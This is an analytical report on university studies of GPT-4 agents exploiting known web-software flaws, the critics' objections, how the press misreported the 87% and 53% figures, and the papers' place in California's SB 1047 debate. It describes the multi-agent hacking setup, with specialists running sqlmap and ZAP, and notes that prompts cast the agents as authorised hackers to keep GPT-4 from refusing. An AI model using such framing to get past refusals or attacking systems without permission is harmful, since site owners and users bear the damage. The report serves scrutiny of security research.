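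The town library still running Lendlib 2.0 leaks its borrowers' addresses whether an agent invents the harmful search text or copies it from a web page. Rohlf's objection matters more for flaws without a public exploit and for judging GPT-4's own ability. He accepted that the agent was a legitimate demonstration of automation, and compared it to "an intelligent scanner and crawler". He warned against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI". Kang had made a similar point to Dark Reading, saying that the agent could do nothing an expert human couldn't.

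Rohlf saw "little evidence" that the language models of early 2024 could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits by itself from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser.

### "Emergent capability"

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Because GPT-4 succeeded where nine other models scored zero, Fang and colleagues wrote that their results "suggest an 'emergent capability'", but added that "more investigation is required". Their conclusion mentions only "the possibility" of such a capability. Rohlf rejected the idea but overlooked these hedges.

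The evidence for emergence is weak all the same. Fang and colleagues cite a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that an apparent leap in ability can result from the way researchers score a task. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and in April an attempt with a description took about 24 actions on average. Suppose that a model has to get all 24 right, and that its chance of success is the same for each. Then

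0.99^24 ≈ 0.79  0.90^24 ≈ 0.08  0.80^24 ≈ 0.005

A model that gets 99% of its actions right completes the attack 79% of the time. One that gets 80% right completes it about once in 200 attempts, and would probably have scored zero in this study. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a moderate difference in reliability can make one model appear to have a capability that another lacks. The researchers did notice that the other models seemed much worse at using tools. Kang told Dark Reading that GPT-4 also seemed much better at planning, and that nobody outside OpenAI could be sure why because the company had not released details of the model's training.

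### Other practitioners

On 22 April, Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended Rohlf's article to readers of Dailydave, a security mailing list. The Stack, a technology news site, showed the paper to Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, who was also critical, saying that it "shows no real evidence". He complained that it contained no test results. The paper reports success rates but not the agent's output, and it is unclear which he meant.

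Taggart, a security practitioner, read the paper after seeing Dark Reading's story and wrote "I smell BS". He would have been shocked if a modern language model could not write an exploit for such familiar types of flaw, and he wanted to see the exploits. He also dismissed the finding that GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of cases, saying random guessing among five types would do as well.

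His suspicion has some basis. Five of the 15 flaws involve running a script in another visitor's browser, so an agent that always guessed this type would be right exactly a third of the time. But the researchers counted an identification if it occurred in any of five attempts, and random guessing among five equally likely types would produce the right one at least once in 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67% of cases. The researchers don't explain what they counted as an identification. Either they required more than the right type, or the agent kept repeating the same guess, as they observed it tended to do.

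In September, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Gregory that as a reviewer he would reject the 87% claim for "too much generalization". He said results would differ between a web service, a print server and a router, and would depend on how many times the researchers had tried. Yang regarded language models as a "co-pilot" for hackers, who still need to give instructions, and he expected world-class hackers to beat the models in a timed contest.

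Yang was the only one of these critics to mention the number of attempts. Rohlf had quoted the February paper's explanation of its five trials, but his April article mentions neither the five attempts nor the 40% single-attempt success rate. Taggart and The Stack also left them out. The 40% figure would have supported their case better than several of the points they made.

Others welcomed the work. In *New AI Security Papers and my TEDx talk on Hackbots*, Thacker called the April paper "great" but unsurprising, because he expected AI agents to outhack humans eventually. The Stack quoted Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, who joked that nobody could have seen this coming. It also quoted the entrepreneur and hacker Robert Grossman, who predicted that sophisticated hackers would adopt language models. In June, Schneier (2024) wrote in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*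 that the group's third paper was important to follow as part of the puzzle of a fully autonomous attack agent. None of the four addressed the question of web search.

### What the authors answered

Neither Kang nor his co-authors seem to have replied to Rohlf by name. The Stack messaged the lead author and received no answer. The nearest thing to a reply in 2024 was Kang's concession to TechRepublic that public information about flaws such as ACIDRain existed, though he said it took some knowledge to use. His remark leaves open whether the agent used that information. In a statement that Waters quoted in July, Kang described GPT-4 as "a powerful tool for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities", although in his own study it had been poor at finding them.

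The group's later work deals with two of the objections. In a revised version of the June paper, and again in the published version, Zhu and colleagues state that they "manually ensured" that their agents did not look up the flaws through search engines or in any other way. They say this when describing their new team of agents, but not about the April agent, which they ran again for comparison. They also write in the published version that the April agent received the "vulnerable endpoints", the places in the software where the flaw could be reached, along with the description. The April paper mentions only the description. If the agent also had the endpoints in the original tests, it had more help than that paper reported.

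Kang eventually made much the same point about sampling as his critics. In *CVE-Bench*, an April 2025 talk about a new set of 40 flaws, Kang (2025) said that he was "picking on my own lab" and asked whether its earlier test set had been representative. He was referring to the flaws in the June study, but the researchers had chosen those in a similar way, from open-source software they could reproduce. In a second talk that May, Kang reported that a later model, GPT-4o, had exploited only about 15% of the new flaws when told about them in advance.

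### The withheld prompts

Outsiders could not settle the dispute over web search because they could not see what the agent had done. Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing the April paper, and the company asked them not to release their prompts to the public. The researchers agreed but offered to share the prompts on request, and none of the critics mentions having asked for them.

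The researchers justified publishing by arguing that it was important to study such attacks in an academic setting, and that the security community and model providers needed to think about how widely to deploy these agents. Kang told the university's reporter, Adams, that he hoped his work would inform policymakers' decisions. The researchers cited the paper that introduced GPT-3, which had won a best-paper award, as precedent for withholding details. A prompt also differs from an exploit for one known flaw because anyone who has the prompt can try it on the next flaw, and no software patch will stop that. Adams quotes an OpenAI spokesperson thanking the researchers for sharing their work.

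Rohlf replied that the attacks were not new, that hiding information from defenders hurts them, and that "bad actors" probably had similar tools already. According to Maruccia, Kang suggested that security organisations could publish less detail about security flaws, but doubted that secrecy would work.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the material. By the researchers' account, OpenAI asked them to withhold only the prompts, but Rohlf noted that they had not released the agent's code or output either. Taggart pointed out that the flaws were already public. A record of the agent's searches, with the prompt removed, would have shown whether it had opened a public exploit. It might also have shown whether the agent could read the vulnerable software's code, which Rohlf could not tell from the paper.

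Without those records, a sceptic would have had to rebuild 15 pieces of software and write a new prompt. A failure would have proved little, because the researchers could have blamed the prompt, as they had when Mary Phuong and colleagues' agents did worse than theirs. A later agent could also have found any exploit that appeared online after the original tests.

### Whether the news carried the objections

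Much of the coverage, including Dark Reading's story of 18 April, appeared before Rohlf's second article. His February review was already online, but the outside experts whom reporters quoted spoke about other things. Dark Reading quoted Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who had tested how well models could tell malicious code from harmless code. ITPro asked Yuval Wollman of CyberProof about criminals' interest in chatbots. ITPro also listed search results among the agent's tools, but did not ask what the agent might have found with them.

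The Stack quoted Rohlf at length on the public exploits, the web search and the missing data. It reported that the agent was given CVE descriptions and tested on 15 flaws, but not that the tests used isolated copies. It also mixed up the two studies, as Waters later did. It quoted the February abstract, in which the researchers say the agent "does not need to know the vulnerability beforehand", as if it described the April results. Shortly after that quote, it reported that the success rate fell to 7% without a CVE description.

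Three articles published after Rohlf's second review omit the objections. DailyAI, a news site, reported on 24 April that the agent was given descriptions of the 15 flaws and succeeded 7% of the time without them, but it did not mention the five attempts at each flaw, the isolated copies used for testing or any criticism. Adams's article of 2 May cites coverage by six news outlets but no critics, and Waters's article of 1 July quotes only the authors. Most reports also omitted that the prompts were secret. Siegal mentioned in BGR that OpenAI had asked for them to be withheld, but Dark Reading, ITPro, DailyAI and Waters did not.

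Gregory, writing for IBM, was the only reporter who returned to the story with doubts, having begun to wonder how a human professional would do on the same tasks. Her interview with Yang ran under a headline that repeated the 87% figure and included the question "Is it really that impressive?" The interview does not mention the CVE descriptions, the 7%, the 15 flaws or the isolated copies, so readers needed her first article to understand Yang's complaint about generalisation. That article still has its original headline and does not include his objections. At TechSpot, the corrections appear only in the readers' comments below the story.

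## The zero-day headline of June 2024 and the later revision of its number

In April a single GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 flaws when it had their CVE descriptions, and only one when it did not. In the third UIUC paper, Zhu and colleagues tried to improve on the result without descriptions by replacing the single agent with a team. In the first version, dated 2 June 2024, they reported that the team had exploited 53% of a new set of flaws without descriptions. They called those flaws zero-days, although every flaw they listed had a public CVE entry. They later lowered the figure to 42%, but the headlines used 53%.

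### A planner, a manager and six specialists

A single agent has two difficulties when nobody tells it where a flaw is. Each page it opens adds to the text the model has to work from, and a model can take in only a limited amount. The agent also tends to keep trying the kind of attack it started with, as Fang and colleagues had noticed in April. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the job among several agents, all running on GPT-4. A planning agent explores the website and decides which pages to attack and how. It passes its plan to a team manager, which chooses a specialist agent and reads its results. The manager then either sends the same specialist back with more detailed instructions or calls another. The researchers named the system HPTSA, for hierarchical planning and task-specific agents.

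They built six specialists. Four each handle one common type of web flaw, one operates the scanner ZAP, and one is a generalist. All six have a browser, a terminal and tools for handling files. The specialist in database attacks also has sqlmap, one of the programs Rohlf had wanted the group to compare with GPT-4.

Zhu and colleagues describe one attempt on flusity-CMS, a program for managing website content that had two of the flaws in the test. The manager first called the specialist in attacks that run a script in a visitor's browser. On its first run, this agent logged in and stopped with a list of ideas. On its second, it exploited a flaw that was not on the researchers' list, and on its third, it exploited one that was. The database specialist then failed three times. Those failures led the system to send another specialist directly to the site's administration page, and that specialist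 exploited the second listed flaw on its first run. Two other runs failed, so the attempt included nine specialist runs in total. Pass at 5 allows five such attempts, so the agents had many more than five tries at a flaw.

The division of labour greatly improved the results. When the researchers removed the planner and manager and called specialists at random, the single-attempt success rate fell to a thirteenth of the full system's, and pass at 5 fell to a sixth. For the 14 flaws in the published version, the lower single-attempt rate probably means one success in 70 attempts. Replacing the specialists with one general agent halved pass at 5.

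### Help other than a description

The researchers did not give the agents the CVE descriptions, but they did adapt the prompts for each flaw to supply "necessary information, such as a user account". In the flusity-CMS attempt, the account gave the agents access to the site's administration page. An outsider attacking a live site would first have to obtain such an account, or install their own copy of the same free software and study it.

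The researchers also searched the web by hand for documents on each type of attack. They report giving each agent five or six, though the appendix lists one to four, mostly published guides and books. Without the documents, the single-attempt success rate fell by more than half. To keep GPT-4 from refusing, the prompts described the agents as well-meaning hackers working with the owner's permission.

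The choice of flaws gave the agents a less obvious advantage. All the flaws were in open-source web software, a successful exploit of any of them gave a clear sign, and the researchers kept only those they could exploit manually. That last rule is reasonable, because if nobody has made an attack work, a failure may mean only that the copy of the software is faulty. But it also removes any flaw the researchers could not exploit, and it guarantees that every site has a flaw that can be exploited, which a real attacker cannot count on.

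One failure shows how much a description of a vulnerability can help an agent. The team of agents could not exploit a flaw in alf.io, a ticket-reservation system, because the vulnerable address appeared nowhere on the website. The same CVE entry was among the 15 in the April study, where the single agent had the description and exploited the flaw.

### One-days in April, zero-days in June

The alf.io flaw is one of four that appear in both papers. The others are in flusity-CMS, LedgerSMB and a program called Travel Journal. Fang and colleagues presented all four as one-day vulnerabilities in April and as zero-days in June. The flaws had been public throughout, but the researchers had changed how much they told the agent.

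Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that definitions of "zero-day" vary, and define zero-days as flaws "unknown to the deployer of the system". Their abstract instead describes them as flaws "unknown to the agent ahead of time". Both differ from the usual definition, which depends on whether the software's maker and its defenders know of the flaw. Suppose that on 20 May nobody at the town library has read the entry for Lendlib's flaw. By the definition in the body of the paper, the flaw is a zero-day for that library, even though it has been public for five weeks and the patch is free. The abstract's definition would make it a zero-day for an agent that has not seen the entry and a one-day for an agent that has, even if both attack the same website on the same afternoon.

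The group seems to have chosen "zero-day" to contrast with "one-day", its April term for flaws the attacker knew about. It called the test in which the attacker did not know about the flaw "the zero-day exploit setting". In April Fang and colleagues had described that test simply as removing the CVE descriptions. The new name is reasonable in that an agent that has never read about a flaw is in much the same position as an attacker before disclosure, and using only flaws newer than GPT-4's knowledge cutoff was meant to ensure this. Researchers also need to understand the flaws in a test already, or they cannot score it. But the set contained only flaws that people had already managed to find and report. The unlisted flaw in flusity-CMS may be the closest to a zero-day in the ordinary sense, but the researchers do not say whether anyone knew about it.

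The June 2024 paper also describes zero-days as particularly harmful because whoever runs the system cannot prepare for them, citing a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş. A reader of Bruce Schneier's blog looked up that study, which defines a zero-day attack as one that uses a vulnerability "that has not been disclosed publicly". The flaws in the June test became public between 1 February and 24 May 2024, so the people running the software could have prepared for them.

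Schneier told his readers on 17 June that "the LLMs aren't finding new vulnerabilities". He explained zero-days as flaws that the models were not trained on, and his readers argued about it for two days. One insisted that security professionals recognise only the original meaning. Another answered that the researchers had defined their term and that a discussion of their work should use that definition. That is a fair answer for people reading the paper, but those who see only a headline don't get the definition.

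### From eight of 15 to six of 14

The first version reported a success rate of 53% within five attempts (pass at 5), or eight of 15 flaws. The text referred to 15 flaws but the tables listed 14, and the single-attempt success rate was 33.3% in the results but 18% in the section on costs. An attempt cost $4.39 on average, and the researchers' figure of $24.39 per successful exploit is based on the 18% rate. At 33.3%, a successful exploit would have cost about $13.

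In a revised version, Zhu and colleagues reported 14 flaws, a pass at 5 of 42% and a single-attempt rate of 18%. Six flaws out of 14 is 42.9%, so they appear to have rounded down. Removing the fifteenth flaw does not explain the whole change, because even if it had been one of the eight successes, seven of 14 would remain, or 50%. At least one other flaw must have gone from exploited to not exploited. The published version does not mention the earlier figure, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers repeated the tests or judged the old ones more strictly. Outsiders cannot check, because the group withheld its code and prompts at OpenAI's request.

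The two results are statistically close. The 95% Wilson interval is roughly 30% to 75% for eight of 15, and 21% to 67% for six of 14. Neither sample was random, so the real uncertainty is greater. The lower figure is still preferable because it agrees with the list of flaws and with the costs. News articles took the phrase "more than half" from the first version, and it is no longer true.

The group also ran April's single agent on the new flaws. The ratios in the published version imply these counts:

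| Agent | Flaws exploited in five attempts |
|---|---|
| Single agent with descriptions | 11 of 14 |
| Team without descriptions | 6 of 14 |
| Single agent without descriptions | 3 of 14 |

The team exploited twice as many flaws as the single agent under the same condition. The abstract's figure, an improvement of "up to 4.3×", is the ratio of their single-attempt success rates, probably 13 successes in 70 attempts for the team and three in 70 for the single agent.

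The paper appeared in March 2026 in the conference proceedings of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL). It keeps the revised numbers and adds several comparisons. MetaGPT, a general-purpose system of cooperating agents, exploited none of the flaws. The researchers also replaced GPT-4 with o3, a later OpenAI model designed for step-by-step reasoning. It reached a pass at 5 of 36% and a single-attempt rate of 16%. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the supplied documents without adapting them to the website. With o3 the system exploited five flaws, one fewer than with GPT-4, which does not show that o3 was worse at hacking in general, only that it did not benefit from a system built around GPT-4.

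The published version, which still has "Zero-Day" in its title, discusses the study's limits at more length than the first version did. The researchers concede that choosing only open-source web software may have biased the sample, and that a gap remains between their sandbox and real systems. Their claim about cost, however, became stronger. They estimate that a human expert would need an hour and a half to explore a website, at a cost of $75. In June 2024 they called this "not dramatically higher" than the agents' cost, and in 2026 they used the same figures to say it was higher by a factor of 3.1.

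### The New Atlas article, line by line

The technology site New Atlas gave the June paper its best-known headline, "GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate". The number was correct at the time, but the article does not explain that a flaw counted as hacked if any of five attempts succeeded. "Success rate" therefore suggests that about half of the attacks worked, when fewer than one in five did by the researchers' own cost calculation.

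According to the article's opening sentence, the researchers hacked "more than half their test websites" with bots that were "spawning new bots at will". The 53% is a share of flaws, not websites, and two of the flaws were in the same program. The researchers had also designed all six specialists in advance, so the planner and the manager could only choose which to call and how often. The article's second sentence describes the flaws as "previously-unknown", but those in the preprint's tables had been public for nine days to four months when it appeared.

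New Atlas then covers the April study, describing one-day vulnerabilities as flaws "for which a fix hasn't yet been released", but usually the fix exists and the system's owner has not installed it. The article mentions that GPT-4 had the CVE list, though it ends that sentence with "on its own" and omits that GPT-4's success rate was 7% without the descriptions.

In that sentence, New Atlas also says that GPT-4 exploited 87% of "critical-severity CVEs". Only two of the 15 flaws that Fang and colleagues tested were critical, and GPT-4 exploited one of them, or 50%. It succeeded on the flaw in a WordPress plugin and failed on the one in Hertzbeat. The mistake probably comes from the April abstract, which says the 15 flaws "include ones categorized as critical severity" and then gives the 87% for "these vulnerabilities". A quick reader could take "these" to mean the critical ones. GPT-4 did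 exploit seven of the eight flaws rated high or critical, which is 87.5%, so "high or critical" would have been almost right, but nothing in the article suggests that New Atlas made that calculation.

The article calls the agents "self-propagating", which in computer security describes worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. HPTSA does not copy itself to other machines. One agent calls another on the researchers' own system, and the targets were isolated copies.

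New Atlas also reports that the team was "550% more efficient" than a single model. The first version's abstract claimed an improvement of "up to 4.5×", which is an increase of up to 350%. The writer seems to have read this as 4.5 times *more*, or 5.5 times as successful, and then turned that into "550% more". The article's next figures do not support 550% either. It reports, correctly for the first version, that the team exploited eight of the 15 flaws and the single agent three, an increase of 167%.

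Near the end, the article attributes to Kang the remark that GPT-4 in chatbot mode is "insufficient for understanding LLM capabilities". The phrase makes more sense as a comment on testing than as a description of GPT-4. People who try a model only as a chatbot will not learn what it can do as an agent, as Kang argued in an interview later that month. The article's writer also tried the kind of chatbot test whose value Kang disputed, asking ChatGPT whether it could exploit zero-days. It answered that it could not.

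### The copies and the "Cornell study"

The New Atlas article ends with the credit "Source: Cornell University arxiv". Cornell hosted arXiv, where the group had posted its preprint, but had no other part in the research. On 9 June Jim Love published a rewrite of the article on the site Tech News Day. He added "Cornell Study" to the headline and ended with "Source: Cornell University". The label probably came from the shortened credit. Love's article never mentions the University of Illinois, where the group worked.

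Love repeated the error about critical flaws and the 550%. He also turned the garbled remark about chatbots into a new claim, that GPT-4 in chatbot mode "cannot understand or exploit vulnerabilities". Inside Telecom's *GPT-4 Successfully Breaks Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* changed the "self-propagating" agents to "self-replicating" ones. It also said that GPT-4 exploited 87% of critical flaws "without requiring any assistance", directly after explaining that the researchers had given it the CVE list.

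Slashdot's *Teams of Coordinated GPT-4 Bots Can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities, Researchers Warn*, posted on 10 June, dropped the word "critical" but contained other errors. It reported that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of "newly-discovered" flaws and that the team had now achieved "even better results". The new figure was in fact lower, 53%, though on a harder task. The post also omitted that the April agent had been given descriptions of the flaws, a detail in Slashdot's own headline two months earlier. One reader titled a comment "Not a zero day".

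Short summaries on other sites carried the error further. This Week Health's summary of the New Atlas article, for people who run hospital computer systems, refers to 87% of critical-severity vulnerabilities "from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list". This makes a test of two critical flaws sound like a result for the whole catalogue. Another summary of New Atlas, on the site Best of AI, credits the team of agents with both the 87% and the eight zero-days, although the 87% was the result for April's single agent.

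The security company ThreatDown also gave the 550% figure in its article *Teams of AI agents can exploit zero-day vulnerabilities*, though the article quotes the paper and explains the knowledge cutoff correctly. It says the team exploited eight flaws "despite no previous knowledge of their existence". The agents had no such knowledge, but the statement appears beside a paragraph on what criminals gain from flaws with no known solution, so readers will probably think nobody knew about the eight flaws.

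### Reporters who worked from the paper

Two reports from June mention the five attempts, which none of the 13 reports on the April study did. Gooding (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, written for the security company Socket, gave a "pass at 5 attempts of 53%" and pointed out that the sample was narrow. She also reported a single-attempt rate of 33.3% and, two paragraphs later, an overall success rate of 18%, although these are the same measure. She copied this contradiction from the paper, and apparently nobody noticed it.

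CyberInsider's *AI Chatbots Can Exploit Zero-Day Flaws When They Work in Tandem* explained the number best, as a 53% success rate "within five attempts", and added that the researchers had used a controlled environment. However, it reversed the cost comparison, reporting that the agents were more expensive than a human expert.

Only Brinkmann (2024), in *AI is now capable of exploiting 0-Day vulnerabilities without description* on his site Chipp.in, included the 7% from April. He called the April flaws "0-day" too, defining the term as security issues that are "very recent", and wrote that the chance of success had risen from 7% to 53%. But those figures come from different sets of flaws, and the April set included software other than websites. On the June flaws, the single agent without descriptions exploited three of 15, or 20%, so the team of agents raised the success rate from 20% to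 53%.

IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days*, published on 21 June, drew on an interview with Kang. It mentions the sandbox, the 15 flaws and the knowledge cutoff, and quotes "a pass at 5 of 53%" without explaining the term. Kang criticised the large AI companies, which he said had claimed that their models were no better than automatic scanners at finding vulnerabilities. "But this is not actually the case," he said. The scanners he tested did score zero on these flaws, but one of his agents was operating ZAP and another had sqlmap, so the test partly compared a scanner alone with a scanner operated by a model. He also said that nothing prevented an attacker from using the same method. The article does not mention the user accounts or the documents that the agents received.

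The table records the same conditions as the April table. The first two columns cover what each text includes about the earlier study, and the others cover the June test.

| Text | Earlier agent had descriptions | 7% without them | 15 flaws | Best of five attempts | Isolated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Atlas | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only "test websites" |
| Tech News Day, after New Atlas | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only "test websites" |
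| Inside Telecom | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only "test websites" |
| Slashdot | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Schneier | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gooding | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| CyberInsider | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brinkmann | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| ThreatDown | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| IT Brew | Only in a quotation | No | Yes | Named, not explained | Yes |

None of these outlets appears to have replaced the 53% figure or noted the revision. New Atlas still had it in its headline in November 2025, and Tech News Day still had it in June 2026, three months after the conference paper with the lower figure came out. IT Brew's article was unchanged in October 2026, and in November ThreatDown's page still credited the team with eight flaws out of 15. The researchers share responsibility because they didn't draw attention to the change, and a reporter would have had to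 reopen a paper with the same title to discover it.

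## The papers in debates on frontier AI laws, 2024 and 2025

While reporters were repeating the 87% and 53% figures, California's legislature was debating how to regulate AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, the month of the first UIUC paper. The bill dealt explicitly with cyberattacks, but there is little sign that anybody cited the papers in debating it. The detailed analyses by the Senate's judiciary committee and the Assembly's privacy committee do not cite them or use the 87% figure. Nor do the sponsors' published answers to common questions, the letter of support from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, or the policy report that the governor commissioned after vetoing the bill.

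The papers may still be cited elsewhere in the record, such as in legislators' floor speeches or the letters that many companies and campaign groups wrote. Kang also told the university's reporter that he had talked to policymakers and congressional staff, and such conversations do not produce citations.

### A bill about models that did not exist yet

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis written for members before a hearing on 2 April, describes the March version of the bill. That version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer would have had to decide whether it could rule out certain "hazardous capabilities". If it could not, it would have had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down, and test it after training. The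 developer could not have released the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Under the bill, a model had a hazardous capability if it could cause at least $500 million of damage, either by helping someone carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. Wiener put the largest models of the time at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. The bill therefore didn't cover GPT-4, which achieved almost all the successes in the UIUC papers.

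Wiener conceded that existing models did not have hazardous capabilities, but argued that they showed "warning signs indicating that substantially larger models may possess such capabilities". He explained that a model's average performance rises fairly predictably with the computing power used in training, but its performance on any single task is harder to predict, so developers need to test for dangerous abilities. In their FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the sponsors also accepted that current models lacked such extreme capabilities.

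The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), dated 18 June, comes closest to a verdict on GPT-4. In it, Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney asked whether "ChatGPT4" could cause a "critical harm", the term that had replaced "hazardous capability" in the bill. They answered "Possible, but unlikely" and cited no source for that judgement, although all three UIUC papers were public by then.

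The papers were less useful to the supporters than one might expect, because the supporters needed evidence about how fast abilities were growing and the papers measured what one model could do. Pressing the GPT-4 results hard would even have made the threshold difficult to defend. If GPT-4 could already do $500 million of damage, a threshold at ten times its size was too high.

### What the supporters offered as evidence

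The Senate staff could not have used the April or June papers, which appeared after their analysis. The February paper was available, and one passage in the analysis is on a similar subject. In it, the Center for AI Safety, whose action fund co-sponsored the bill, wrote of impressive new demonstrations of AI agents "taking hundreds of independent actions without human oversight". The Center named none of them, but the UIUC agents fit the description poorly, because they took dozens of actions rather than hundreds and the Center dated the demonstrations to "this past week", when the February paper was probably several weeks old.

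The Center then quoted METR, a non-profit that had done early safety testing on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had said it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 would be unable to replicate themselves or cause catastrophic harm. This statement was more relevant to the bill than a test of GPT-4 would have been, because it concerned the next generation of models. But it is a judgement by experienced testers, and the analysis gives no tasks or success rates that a legislator could use to check it.

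Experimental results would have been most useful against the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which complained that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The Senate staff replied that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly warned of such harms, and quoted Hinton and Bengio in support of the bill. They were answering a factual objection with an appeal to authority. They could have answered more concretely by citing the February paper, in which a model already on sale exploited 11 of 15 flaws on practice websites, with five attempts at each and nobody directing its steps. The Chamber could then have fairly replied that success on practice websites doesn't show that a model could attack a power grid.

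The Assembly staff could have drawn on all three papers by June, but Sharp and Tosney reprinted the Senate committee's pages on the risks of AI and devoted their own analysis to amendments. The sources they added in that analysis include an investment firm's blog, a leaked description of GPT-4 on Twitter and OpenAI's documentation, which they used to work out how much computing power or data goes into training. Most of the evidence of danger that the Assembly committee received had therefore been collected by the Senate staff in March, before the two UIUC papers that attracted the most attention came out.

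### From 15 flaws to $500 million

Applying the UIUC results to the cyberattack clause would have required estimating dollars of damage from success rates. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that supported the bill, raised the general problem with the Senate committee. It said the $500 million figure would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing" and recommended removing it. The institute argued that developers should properly assess any system that could help attack critical infrastructure, regardless of the likely cost of the damage.

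A rough calculation shows what is missing. In April, Fang and colleagues put the cost of a successful exploit at $8.80. Suppose that each break-in caused $100,000 of damage, which is an invented figure. An attacker would need

$500,000,000 / $100,000 = 5,000

break-ins, at a total cost of $44,000. The June version of the bill counted damage "over multiple related incidents", so many small attacks could in principle have reached the threshold. But the calculation assumes 5,000 critical systems that are as easy to break into as the researchers' 15 test cases, and that nobody responds after the first few hundred attacks. The papers don't support either assumption. Even the $50 million that thieves had taken from a cryptocurrency exchange with a form of the ACIDRain attack is only a tenth of the threshold.

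Chris Rohlf's question of whether GPT-4 had only copied public exploits was also relevant to the bill. Under the March version, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. A developer could have argued, much as Rohlf did, that an attacker could have used a search engine instead.

Sharp and Tosney thought this exemption too broad. They pointed out that a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the law because its maker could as easily have used a knife. The committee's amendment exempted only harms that result from information in the model's output that is "otherwise publicly accessible". Harm from a chatbot repeating a published exploit for a town library's catalogue would have been exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption would have covered harm from an agent that used the same exploit to take borrowers' addresses.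 The agent does more than provide information, but its model still acts by writing text, so a lawyer could have argued either way. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording.

The bill also required developers to consider what a model could do after "post-training modifications", which the June text defined to include giving the model access to tools and combining it with other software. The UIUC researchers had done this to GPT-4, although neither committee's staff connected the provision to the papers. A developer who tested GPT-4 only as a chatbot would not have learned what it could do as an agent. This was probably the papers' most useful lesson for a legislator, and it holds whether the success rate was 87% or 40%.

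The June text also required developers to describe their tests in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The UIUC papers would not have met that standard because they omitted the prompts, code and output.

### "Hypothetical" risks

The bill's opponents had as much reason to cite the papers as its supporters did, since the April paper's abstract reports the fall to 7%. Their best-known objections were more general. Eight of California's representatives in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. NetChoice, another technology trade group, made the same complaint in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* and added that researchers were only beginning to understand AI's risks and how to reduce them.

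The UIUC results show that the word "hypothetical" was only partly accurate. GPT-4 exploited real flaws in real software, and the researchers checked that it had. The damage remained hypothetical because the tests used isolated copies of the software, and the larger models that the bill was about were also still hypothetical.

The law professor Mark Lemley made a different objection in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. He called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" and thought that many people were confusing an ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. Hacking tests are useful here because an agent can't pass by sounding intelligent; its exploit has to work. But the UIUC agents attacked systems that researchers had told them to attack, so the results don't show whether a model would do so against its operators' wishes.

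The Foundation for American Innovation's *California’s Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* criticised the requirement to certify a model's safety before training it, because it is not always possible to know a model's capabilities in advance. The history of GPT-4 supports this criticism, since OpenAI had been selling access to the model for almost a year before Fang and colleagues reported that it could break into websites. The delay also supports the bill's other requirement, that developers test a model before releasing it. The Assembly committee's amendments removed the option of certifying a model as safe before training and kept the testing requirement.

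The papers would have helped the bill's supporters most against the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber objected, on behalf of a coalition of industry associations, that the bill equated size with risk, when smaller or weaker models "can present much greater risks". In the April tests, GPT-4 succeeded where nine other models, most of them open-source, failed completely. This is some evidence that hacking ability rose with general ability, as the bill assumed, although the tests left out GPT-4's main commercial rivals. The researchers also did not test models built for malicious purposes, which were the ones the Chamber had in mind.

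Some commentators judged SB 1047 mainly by what it would require of developers. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through its provisions in his *Guide to SB 1047* and called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". A day after the Assembly vote, an opinion piece in TIME, *The Problem With California's SB 1047* (2024), warned that enacting it would be "a grave mistake".

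### The veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly approved the bill on 28 August 2024 (Ghaffary, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*). Before the Assembly vote, Wiener had accepted a change that Anthropic requested. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*, the amended bill would let the attorney general sue only if a critical harm had happened or was imminent, not over negligent safety practices alone. This made laboratory findings less useful for enforcement. A test like those at UIUC might show that a developer had been careless about its model's abilities, but it could hardly show that $500 million of damage was about to occur.

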